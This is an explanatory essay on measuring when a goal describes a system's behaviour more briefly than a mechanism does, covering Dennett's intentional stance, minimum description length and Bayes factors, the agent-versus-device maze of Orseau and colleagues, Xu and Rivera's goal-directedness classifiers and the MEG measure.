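# Measuring when goals describe behaviour more briefly than mechanisms do

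## Goals, mechanisms and description length

An *intentional description* of a system predicts its behaviour from a goal, and where needed from beliefs, by assuming that the system pursues the goal more or less well. A *mechanical description* maps the system's inputs and past outputs directly to its next output, without using a goal. Both often fit the same system. For example, one can predict a chess program's moves by working out what would win the game or by following the program's instructions one at a time. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several ways of deciding which description is better. Most of these amount to counting the bits needed to state each description and correct its mistakes.

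Such a measure is useful to people who assess AI systems. Tests cover a limited number of situations, but if a goal describes a system well, an assessor can work out what the system would do in untested ones. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, also mention an ongoing dispute over how far large language models count as agents, which is hard to settle without a number to compute.

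### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who introduced the distinction, asks in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. In the *physical stance*, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the input energy through the circuits until a reply comes out of the printer. Dennett thought this a pointless labour but held that it would work in principle. In the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics and follows the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. In the *intentional stance*, the player ignores the program as well, supposes that the machine has certain information about the board and the goal of checkmate, works out the most rational move, and expects the machine to make it.

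Intentional predictions take less effort than design-stance predictions but are riskier. Both fail if a part breaks. An intentional prediction also fails if the program plays badly, or if the person predicting is a weaker player than the program and cannot find the best move. Dennett thought the risk worth taking because the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the code.

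Later measures have little room for the design stance. A program and a circuit diagram both count as mechanical descriptions, since both give the next output without naming a goal. This classification is imperfect, because the design stance relies on what each part is *for*. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the stances into a Bayesian comparison between two classes of model and leaves out the design stance.

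Orseau and colleagues borrow three of Dennett's examples to show where a goal helps. A falling stone follows a parabola. Someone could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but many other paths also end there, so the parabola would still need explaining, and Newtonian physics gives it directly. A thermostat is a borderline case: "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, the goal is much the simpler description. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, which plays at a high level even without look-ahead search. The network is purely reactive, taking in a position and returning a move. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. A goal can therefore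 be the simpler description of a system's behaviour even if the system does no internal planning.

A goal can also fit behaviour perfectly and be useless for predicting it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) considers the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects this explanation because it adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he had tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

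McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that every system that takes inputs and gives outputs, possibly with some randomness, has at least one interpretation on which it acts optimally towards a goal, though the interpretation may be trivial. We therefore learn little about a system by finding a goal that fits it. The goal has to describe the system better than a mechanism does, which requires a definition of "better".

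Dennett argues that observers who could predict behaviour entirely from physics, with no need of beliefs or desires, would still miss something. He is answering an objection, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, that a goal only ever does better for observers who are too slow to do the physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of indefinitely many finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Martians who compute each of these separately have not seen what these actions have in common. This is a decent argument that the pattern does not depend on the observer's limitations, but it gives no way to measure how much of a pattern there is.

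### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, took the measure from information theory. He had a program print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. He then added random noise, which spoiled 1 percent of the dots in the cleanest frame and 50 percent in the worst.

Sending one of these frames as a *bit map*, which lists every dot, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The cleanest frame takes far fewer bits if we describe the bars and then list the few dots that don't fit them. The list of exceptions grows with the noise, and at 50 percent noise the description in terms of bars is on average slightly longer than the bit map, because it uses some bits to describe bars that the exceptions then override. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter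 than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

The description does not have to be right everywhere. Describing the dots as bars still takes fewer bits than listing every dot, even when a quarter of the dots are wrong. By the same reasoning, a goal that a system pursues clumsily can still be a real pattern in its behaviour.

The criterion also requires a description to belong to a system that could describe any frame. Naming the frames A to F and sending only "F" therefore doesn't count as a description shorter than 900 bits, because names for all possible 900-dot frames would need up to 900 bits each. Likewise, naming a goal takes enough bits to pick it out of the *hypothesis class*, the set of goals that the measure may consider.

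Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule, to show how dots can be described as chess players. In principle, about 10 trillion cells could form a universal computer that plays chess against itself. Someone who recognises the game can predict the next configuration by working out white's best move, instead of computing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Dennett calls the scale of the compression stupendous, but he seems to treat a shorter description and less calculation as the same saving. The rule of Life takes only a few lines to state, and much of what the chess reading saves is calculation, which a count of the bits in a description ignores.

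A short description of a person's behaviour is short partly because it leaves information out. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, works out how an eliminative materialist, someone who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, could use this to answer Dennett. One can infer who a person is and roughly what she is doing from a complete physical record of her, but nobody can recover her exact coordinates from "she is sitting in the next room". Champagne ultimately sides with Dennett, arguing that all science discards information in this way, Newton's laws included. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises the related difficulty that the practice of data scientists complicates any reading of high-level models as compressed records of fine-grained behaviour.

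These objections apply when someone compares a goal with a particle-by-particle record, because the two do not cover the same facts. They are much weaker if both descriptions have to account for the same data. The formal measures ensure this by fixing the data in advance as the system's outputs, given its inputs. For a chess program, the goal and the mechanism must then both account for the moves, and the goal does not have to account for the voltages.

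### Policies, utility functions and planners

A precise comparison needs some terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with learning from rewards. At each step, the system receives an observation and takes an action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which may include everything that has happened so far. A *utility function* defines a goal precisely by assigning numbers to outcomes or histories, such as 1 for reaching a red balloon and 0 for everything else. An *environment model* gives the probability of each next observation after each action. A *planner* is the procedure that turns a utility function and an environment model into a policy, for example by estimating the utility each available action leads to and choosing the action with the highest estimate.

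We can't predict behaviour from a goal alone. To predict the next move from "It wants the red balloon", we also need a map of the grid and some way of finding a route. The map represents the system's beliefs, which may be wrong, so McGregor and colleagues allow the environment in the description to differ from the one the system is really in. Real systems also make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, where ε might be 0.05. Without this allowance, a single wrong move would rule out the goal.

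*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour and infers the utility function that would explain it. Researchers have used it to recover a person's intentions from her actions. But it would also infer a goal for the lectern, and, as Orseau and colleagues point out, it does not establish whether a system should be treated as an agent.

### Code length and the Bayes factor

The *code length* is the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data given that model. In the data part, an outcome of probability p takes −log2 p bits, so less likely outcomes take more bits. A fair coin toss takes one bit, one of four equally likely actions takes two, and one of 1,024 equally likely items takes ten.

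The logarithm comes from Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) restate in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. If no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can always tell where one ends, the codeword lengths ℓ must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1. A codeword of length ℓ therefore takes a share 2^(−ℓ) of a fixed total, just as an outcome takes a share of the total probability. Conversely, any probability distribution gives a code with lengths −log2 p, rounded up to whole bits, and no code beats it by more than about a bit. Encoding a long run of actions as a single message requires rounding only once, so a single action can account for a fraction of a bit.

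Dennett remarks in a footnote that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess. If the remaining moves are equally likely, knowing the goal shortens the description of each move by log2 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The model costs bits too. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes the *two-part code*, which picks the hypothesis H that minimises

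L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log2 P(D|H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with the help of H. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode, while a polynomial that runs through every point leaves no errors but needs a long list of coefficients. The curve with the smallest total, L(H) + L(D|H), is usually in between. He warns that L(H) is the problematic term because the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another, whereas L(D|H) has only one reasonable definition.

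The two-part code determines which of two patterns is the better description, a question Dennett left to taste. In his story two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones uses the plain bars and expects 33 percent errors. Brown finds more structure in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated pattern reduces the errors to 5 percent. Both get rich, and each can call his own pattern real. Given the pattern, encoding 900 dots takes about 823 bits at Jones's error rate and about 258 at Brown's. Brown's pattern is therefore the better description if it takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's, and otherwise Jones's is better.

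Bayesian statisticians would compare probabilities instead. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one class of models divided by its probability under another. Let G be a class of goals and M a class of mechanisms, and let the code length for each class be −log2 of the probability that the class gives to the data. Subtracting one from the other gives

L_M(D) − L_G(D) = log2 [ P(D|G) / P(D|M) ],

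so the difference between the code lengths is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. If the goals are one bit shorter, the data are twice as probable under the goals. If they are ten bits shorter, the data are 1,024 times as probable.

With the two-part code this holds only approximately. The probability of the data under a whole class is a sum over all its members, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the two-part code keeps only the largest term. Since no term is negative, the sum is at least as large as that term. From this, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) derives that the Bayesian code is never longer than the two-part code, up to an additive constant, and that the gap closes as the probability concentrates on one hypothesis. The two codes agree on the single best hypothesis, as *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*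 (2025) notes, but they can still disagree about which class describes the data more briefly.

### A goal against a table of reflexes

Suppose that a system chooses among four actions at every step. Without any model each action costs two bits.

In the intentional description, specifying one goal out of 1,024 candidates takes 10 bits. The goal predicts 95 percent of the actions, and the misses are spread evenly over the other three possible actions. Encoding a correctly predicted action takes −log2 0.95, or about 0.074 bits, and encoding a miss takes −log2 (0.05/3), or about 5.9 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 5.9, or about 0.37 bits per action.

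The mechanical description is a table of reflexes. Its size comes from the toy grid of Orseau and colleagues, where a device reacts to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four), which makes 24 contexts. Each entry names one of four actions and takes two bits, so the table takes 48 bits. If the table predicts every action, describing the actions needs no further bits.

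| Actions observed | Plain list (bits) | Goal (bits) | Table (bits) | Difference as a ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 17 | 48 | 1.7 billion to 1 for the goal |
| 60 | 120 | 32 | 48 | 68,000 to 1 for the goal |
| 104 | 208 | 48 | 48 | about even |
| 200 | 400 | 83 | 48 | 38 billion to 1 for the table |

The goal description starts 38 bits shorter than the table, but the difference shrinks by about 0.37 bits with every action, so the table is shorter after about 104 actions. The system itself doesn't change at that point. The table is exactly right from the start, but it takes that many actions for its accuracy to make up for its extra length. The crossing point is also quite sensitive to how accurately the goal predicts actions. A goal that predicted 99 percent of them would remain shorter until about action 393, and one that predicted all of them would always remain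 shorter.

The choice between the two codes can matter just as much. Suppose that after 60 actions the system has met only 12 of the 24 contexts. The two-part code still specifies all 24 table entries, which takes 48 bits. The Bayesian code sums the probabilities of all the tables that agree with the behaviour so far. There are 4^12 of these, because the 12 unused entries could be anything, so the mechanical description takes only 24 bits. The goal description still takes about 32 bits, provided that the other 1,023 goals predict much worse. The table is therefore about 8 bits shorter than the goal under the Bayesian code, but about 16 bits longer under the two-part code.

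All of these sums leave out the length of the planner and the environment model, which are needed to turn a goal into predictions. The ten bits counted for the goal only pick it from a list. In this example, adding a planner of only 38 bits, less than five characters of ordinary text, would make the goal description longer than the table from the first action onwards.

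## Bayesian comparison of agent and device models

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation and tried it on paths through a small simulated maze. They call a mechanical description of a system a *device* and an intentional one an *agent*, which consists of a utility function and a nearly optimal policy for it. The calculation gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour so far.

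### Working backwards from movement to goals

The agent half of the calculation comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out to explain how people can tell what someone is after by watching her move. Their answer is that people do planning in reverse. A planner goes from a goal to actions, and Bayes' rule goes back from the actions to the goal:

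P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

Suppose someone walks all the way round a wall that has a gap in it. Her goal is probably not just behind the gap, because she would have gone through it to get there. The model also has to allow for imperfect planning. Baker and colleagues assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with how well it serves the goal, so a small detour is a more likely mistake than a step in the wrong direction.

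In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked places and rated how likely each place was to be its goal. A model that assumed one fixed goal correlated with these ratings at 0.82, and a model that let the goal change along the way correlated at 0.97. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest move did nearly as well, at 0.96. The gaps were wider in the second experiment, where people saw the path first and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.57 for the fixed-goal model, 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the crude rule. In the third experiment, some dots kept making a detour through the same spot, and only a model with subgoals fitted people's predictions well.

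Baker and colleagues also calculated the joint probability of all the paths in an experiment under each class of goals. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two such probabilities. In each experiment, the class that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgments.

All of this assumes that there is a goal to find. Participants were told that they were watching intelligent aliens. For observers who don't know what they are watching, Baker and colleagues sketched a two-level model that chooses between intentional and inanimate explanations and also picks a particular explanation of the chosen kind. Orseau and colleagues built a model close to this one.

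### The two mixtures

Nobody knows in advance which device or which goal will fit, so each side of the comparison is a *mixture*, a weighted average over a whole class. Write x for the inputs that the system has received and y for its outputs. The device mixture is

M_d(y|x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y|x),

where d(y|x) is the probability that device d gives to the observed outputs, and the weights w_d add up to one. The agent mixture has the same form, with a sum over utility functions u:

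M_g(y|x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y|x).

Computing the policy π_u starts with a planner that finds the best action or actions for u in each situation, giving later utility less weight. If b of the A available actions are best, an agent with error rate ε takes each best action with probability (1 − ε)/b and each of the others with probability ε/(A − b). Splitting the probability among the best actions stops empty goals from fitting all behaviour, because a goal that every action serves equally well, such as being content with anything, predicts no better than guessing.

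The error rate is unknown too. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely, and the integral has an exact solution. With four actions, of which only one is best at each step, a path of T steps that takes the best action k times has probability

π_u(y|x) = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T. Suppose that a system takes the best action on 18 of 20 steps. The formula gives 1/35,910, which is a code length of 10.5 *nats*. Nats are the units that come from using natural logarithms, as Orseau and colleagues do, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Someone who knew beforehand that ε was 0.1 would need 8.7 nats, so not knowing the error rate costs 1.8. Guessing among the four actions would take 27.7.

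Finally, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y|x) / [M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x)].

If L_d and L_g are the two code lengths in nats, this equals 1 / (1 + e^(L_g − L_d)), which depends only on their difference.

The definitions are general enough to cover agents that are unsure about their environment and learn as they go, and classes that contain every computable device or goal, with more weight on short programs. The experiments use only a known map and two small classes chosen by hand.

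### The maze

The system is a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze with four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenters choose its path, so nothing inside the triangle pursues a goal or follows a reflex, and only the path can count as evidence.

There are four possible goals, one for each balloon. Under each goal, reaching its balloon has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0. Each goal has a weight of one quarter, so specifying the right one takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

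A device reacts to one of the 24 contexts already described, which combine the kind of cell in front of the triangle with its last move. Each context has its own probabilities for the four actions, and the mixture averages over all possible values of these probabilities. If a context has come up n times and the system took a certain action m of those times, the mixture gives that action a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. The action taken on the first visit to a context therefore has a probability of 1/4 and takes 1.39 nats to encode, the same as the two bits for an entry in a table of reflexes. If the system always reacts to a context in the same way, its actions on later visits have probabilities of 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on, and each takes fewer nats to encode than the last. Contexts that never come up add nothing to the total.

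We can check this on the simplest path, where the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps. If the circle is a loop of four moves, the triangle meets four contexts six or seven times each, and the rule gives a total of 18.1 nats, compared with the 18.0 that Orseau and colleagues report.

Their code lengths for all the paths are below. The last column converts the differences into odds.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Odds |
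|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Changing goals, without it | 64.5 | 92.1 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
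| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The posterior for the direct path follows from the unrounded code lengths, 18.16 and 11.31. They differ by 6.85 nats, and e^6.85 is about 944, so the path is about 944 times as probable under the agent mixture. The probability of an agent is therefore 944/945, or 99.9 percent.

The same calculation does not give the published figure for the wall-following path. Orseau and colleagues print each description's posterior as a negative logarithm next to its code length. For wall-following, the code lengths are 20.09 and 45.55, so the agent's negative log posterior should be 25.46. They print 17.24, which would make the odds about 31 million to 1 instead of 110 billion to 1. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, but the table doesn't show which. The circling path has a much smaller mismatch (19.40 where the code lengths give 19.47),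 and the other posteriors agree with their code lengths. The wall-follower is classified as a device with either figure.

### What decides the odds

The slow route is stronger evidence for an agent than the direct one, although the triangle takes 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. Each step away from the balloon wastes two moves, because the triangle has to undo it, so as few as 15 bad steps could account for the delay. The other 51 would all have been best actions. A goal that predicts most steps also shortens the description a little with each one, and the slow route has more steps. Orseau and colleagues attribute the result to the blue balloon being hard to reach, which makes up for the poor route.

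For the direct path, odds of 944 to 1 are not overwhelming, and they depend on the prior of one half. An observer who initially believed that one system in a thousand is an agent would end up at roughly even odds. The result also depends on having only four goals. Naming one of N equally likely goals takes ln N nats, so the agent description would lose its advantage at about 3,800 goals, provided that the added goals predicted the path badly. Allowing any combination of just 12 cells to be the target would already give 4,096 goals.

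A larger class of goals could also favour the agent model. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but that the temptation fades once someone describes its reflex of turning right when there is a wall in front. That may well be true, but the calculation doesn't test it, because avoiding walls is not one of the four goals. The odds of 110 billion to 1 are only against the triangle trying to reach a balloon.

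The devices are also at a disadvantage because each detects only one cell and stores only one previous move, while the agent description uses the triangle's position and a full map of the maze. A device with access to its position could store a move for every cell.

Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that the same is true of any measurement of agency, which has to be relative to a reference frame. In the maze, the choice of four goals and 24 contexts is a large part of that frame.

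### Changing goals

On one path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If we assume a single goal, half of this path looks like a string of mistakes. Baker and colleagues had found that people readily infer a change of goal in such cases, and Orseau and colleagues allowed for such changes using a *switching prior*, a technique from data compression.

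After step t, the mixture assumes that the system keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and draws a new one with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes become less expected as the path goes on. The weight of the goal u after each action is

w_u(t+1) = [t/(t + 1)] · w_u(t) · π_u(y_t)/S(y_t) + w_u(1)/(t + 1),

where π_u(y_t) is the probability that the goal u gave to the latest action and S(y_t) is the probability that the whole mixture gave to it. The first term is the ordinary Bayesian update. The second gives every goal back a small share of its starting weight, so that a goal which looked hopeless early on can recover. (The exact average over ε doesn't combine well with switching, so here Orseau and colleagues average over 50 evenly spaced values instead.)

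If the goal never changes, the switching prior adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the code length, which is 3.9 after 50 steps. A change of goal at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats, but allowing for it shortens the agent description from 92.1 nats to 30.3. With the same path and devices, the odds shift from a trillion to one for a device to 700 trillion to one for an agent.

There is a good case for allowing goals to change, since people's goals do. Orseau and colleagues also say that switching goals makes little difference on the other paths, so it doesn't make everything look like an agent. But none of the devices can similarly switch from one set of reflexes to another partway along a path.

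### Random moves

When the triangle moves at random for 100 steps, the posterior probability that it is a device is 92 percent, even though both models describe its moves poorly. Guessing uniformly among the four actions takes 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is 3.0 less than the device mixture takes and 5.5 less than the agent mixture. The posterior cannot show this because it divides all of the probability between agents and devices.

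Both classes contain random behaviour. A device can have equal probabilities in every context. An agent moves at random if ε is 0.75 when one action is best, or 0.5 when two are tied, and Orseau and colleagues find that the best value of ε for this path is around 0.6. So the 92 percent only reflects which mixture assigns less probability to patterns that aren't in the path. If uniform guessing were a third class and each class had a prior of one third, the posterior would be about 95 percent for guessing, 5 percent for devices and less than half a percent for agents.

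It therefore helps to compare both code lengths with that of guessing before looking at the posterior. For the slow route to the blue balloon, guessing would take 91.5 nats. The device description is 8.0 nats shorter than that, and the agent description is 19.5 nats shorter. For running in circles, guessing would take 34.7 nats, so the agent description, at 37.5 nats, is worse than guessing.

### Policies drawn at random

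Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure of this kind that would also work on larger systems. They start from a complete policy, with an action for every state, where Orseau and colleagues start from a path. They then compare two ways of producing the policy by chance. *Uniform policy sampling* picks a random action for each state. *Uniform reward sampling* gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1 and then finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

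G(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling).

G is a Bayes factor that compares an agent model, in which the policy is optimal for a random reward function, with a device model, in which the policy is a random table of actions. With ten states and four actions there are about a million possible policies, so each has a probability of about one in a million under the device model. If a policy were optimal for one in every thousand random reward functions, its G would be about 1,000.

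A random reward function is a very complicated goal because specifying it takes a separate number for every transition. Xu and Rivera therefore add *uniform sparsity sampling*, which assigns rewards to only some transitions. They use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, since a goal that rewards fewer transitions can be described more briefly.

The device model is much weaker here than in the maze. Uniform policy sampling gives an orderly set of reflexes exactly the same probability as a disordered one, so it has no equivalent of the short description that the device mixture finds for running in circles. A policy can therefore have a high G even if a simple reflex would describe it just as well. Xu and Rivera call uniform sampling a rough approximation of the device mixture and find the mixture more elegant.

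Counting all the reward functions for which a policy is optimal is infeasible, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They produce half of the training policies by reward sampling and half by the other method, and train the classifier to distinguish them. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from reward sampling, Bayes' rule implies that G = p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.9 means a G of 9.

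The first test used 10,000 random environments with ten states each. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies made for a reward did so less often, and passed through states with more ways out. But the classifiers could not reliably separate sparse rewards from dense ones. The method also worked poorly in environments with less structure, where the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions almost never repeated, much as randomly picked policies would. If nearly every policy is about equally likely to be optimal for something, G is close to 1 for all of them and provides no evidence about goals.

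The second test was Taxi, a standard game with 500 states in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell these apart. The classifiers did badly on other policies. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the cab got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed roughly the same, although the policies should have looked less goal-directed. The ratings also did not change when they swapped each action with its neighbour in the game's numbering, which makes the cab drive in the opposite direction everywhere. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers had probably learned how often a policy stays put. That is a fair reading, and it means a classifier can separate its training policies well without measuring goal-directedness.

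### From sparse rewards to sparse training

Inferring goals from behaviour is even harder for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which it would work in principle: the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments for the agent, and the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Xu and Rivera instead looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes text.

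Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One copy learned from its errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and another from its errors on a single random token in each text. They treat the first as the counterpart of a dense reward and the second as that of a sparse one. They trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart from their activations, then applied it to copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It ranked these correctly, with one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then full training. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of over 70 percent for the dense case. They also tried a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that uses people's choices between pairs of answers and gives one signal per text. The classifier labelled it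 sparse with about 66 percent accuracy, a result they call tentative.

The classifier detects something that carries over from one dataset to another, but it is hard to see why this should be goal-directedness. In the ten-state environments, a sparse reward function and a dense one are different goals. In the language model experiment, however, the error on a randomly chosen token equals, on average, the mean error over all tokens. Both copies are therefore learning to predict the same solutions, and if that counts as a goal, both have it. The one-token copy gets a noisier and sparser signal, so the classifier may only be detecting how much feedback a model received.

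Xu and Rivera acknowledge part of this problem. They note that there is no reliable ground truth for goal-directedness, and that assuming a certain kind of training produces it would be circular, because that is the hypothesis under test. They add that the classifier may be responding to a quirk of their fine-tuning process.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a model's goals can be identified from its internals. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different means, so a classifier trained on one may not work on the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. If a mouse has learned to find cheese by looking for something yellow, its goal is cheese, but a probe of its brain would find only a representation of yellow.

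Rajcic and Søgaard support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, whose models all started from the same Llama model and who used activations, which are probably easier to read than raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind for the job. However, Xu and Rivera have not shown that their classifier works on any other type of model, where the objection would matter most.

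## Measuring how far a goal improves on random prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal's predictions with uniform guessing, which the maze example used only to check whether either description was any good. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. MEG gives a degree of goal-directedness, whereas Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is an agent. It also does not compare the goal with a class of devices.

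### The most random policy at each level of success

We can't predict behaviour from a goal until we specify how well the system pursues it. Orseau and colleagues specify this with an error rate. MacDermott and colleagues use the *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to choose the most random probability distribution that fits what we know, because any other would add assumptions. *Entropy* measures how random a distribution is, and equals the average code length of its outcomes when the code is based on that same distribution.

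Suppose that an agent earns an average utility of 0.6. Many policies would earn that, and some of them have habits that do nothing for the goal, such as always passing obstacles on the left. The most random of these policies has only the habits that it needs to reach 0.6. MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy for every attainable average utility, from the worst to the best, which gives a set Π_U covering all levels of competence. The score of an observed policy π depends on whichever member of this set predicts it best:

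MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π′(a_t|s_t) − log(1/A) ) ].

Here a_t is the action at step t, s_t is what the agent observes before taking it, A is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the behaviour that π produces. Since −log p is a code length, MEG is the average number of nats that the goal saves when encoding the agent's actions.

For a single decision, the policies in Π_U all have the *softmax* form

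π_β(a|s) = exp(β · E[U|a,s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β · E[U|a′,s]),

where E[U|a,s] is the average utility that follows from action a. The *rationality parameter* β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the better actions become more likely, until at infinity the agent only takes the best. If β is negative, it prefers the worse ones. Baker and colleagues had simply assumed this exponential form, whereas here it follows from the principle of maximum entropy.

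### A mouse and some cheese

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The softmax gives this direction a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a uniform guess it is ln(1/2), or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an infinite β and scores 0.69 nats (exactly one bit), so going the wrong way one time in five lowers the score by almost three quarters.

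A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success. Anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a policy does worse than random. A mouse that always turns right scores zero because it finds the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, even though its moves are perfectly predictable.

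### Finding β and the goal

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, and an imperfect agent won't always do the best thing later. The algorithms therefore work backwards from the last step. They apply to *Markov decision processes*, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. At the last step, the value Q of an action is the average utility that it brings. At every earlier step,

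Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ_a′ exp(β · Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)) ],

where U_t is the utility at step t and s′ is the next state. An ordinary planner would have the value of the best next action where this formula has the logarithm. As Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the log of the summed exponentials acts as a soft version of that maximum. Using Q in the softmax then gives the most random policy for the whole sequence, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that there is exactly one for each attainable average utility.

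The remaining task is to find the β that maximises predictive accuracy. The slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β equals the average utility of the observed policy minus that of the softmax policy, so β should go up if the observed agent does better than the model and down if it does worse. Predictive accuracy has only one peak, so this search cannot end at the wrong one. The 80 percent mouse has an average utility of 0.6. Starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the model mouse has an average utility of 0, so β rises to 0.6. The model mouse's average utility is then 0.54, which raises β to 0.66, and further steps bring it to ln 2, or 0.693. For a perfect agent, β keeps growing without limit, but the score still converges.

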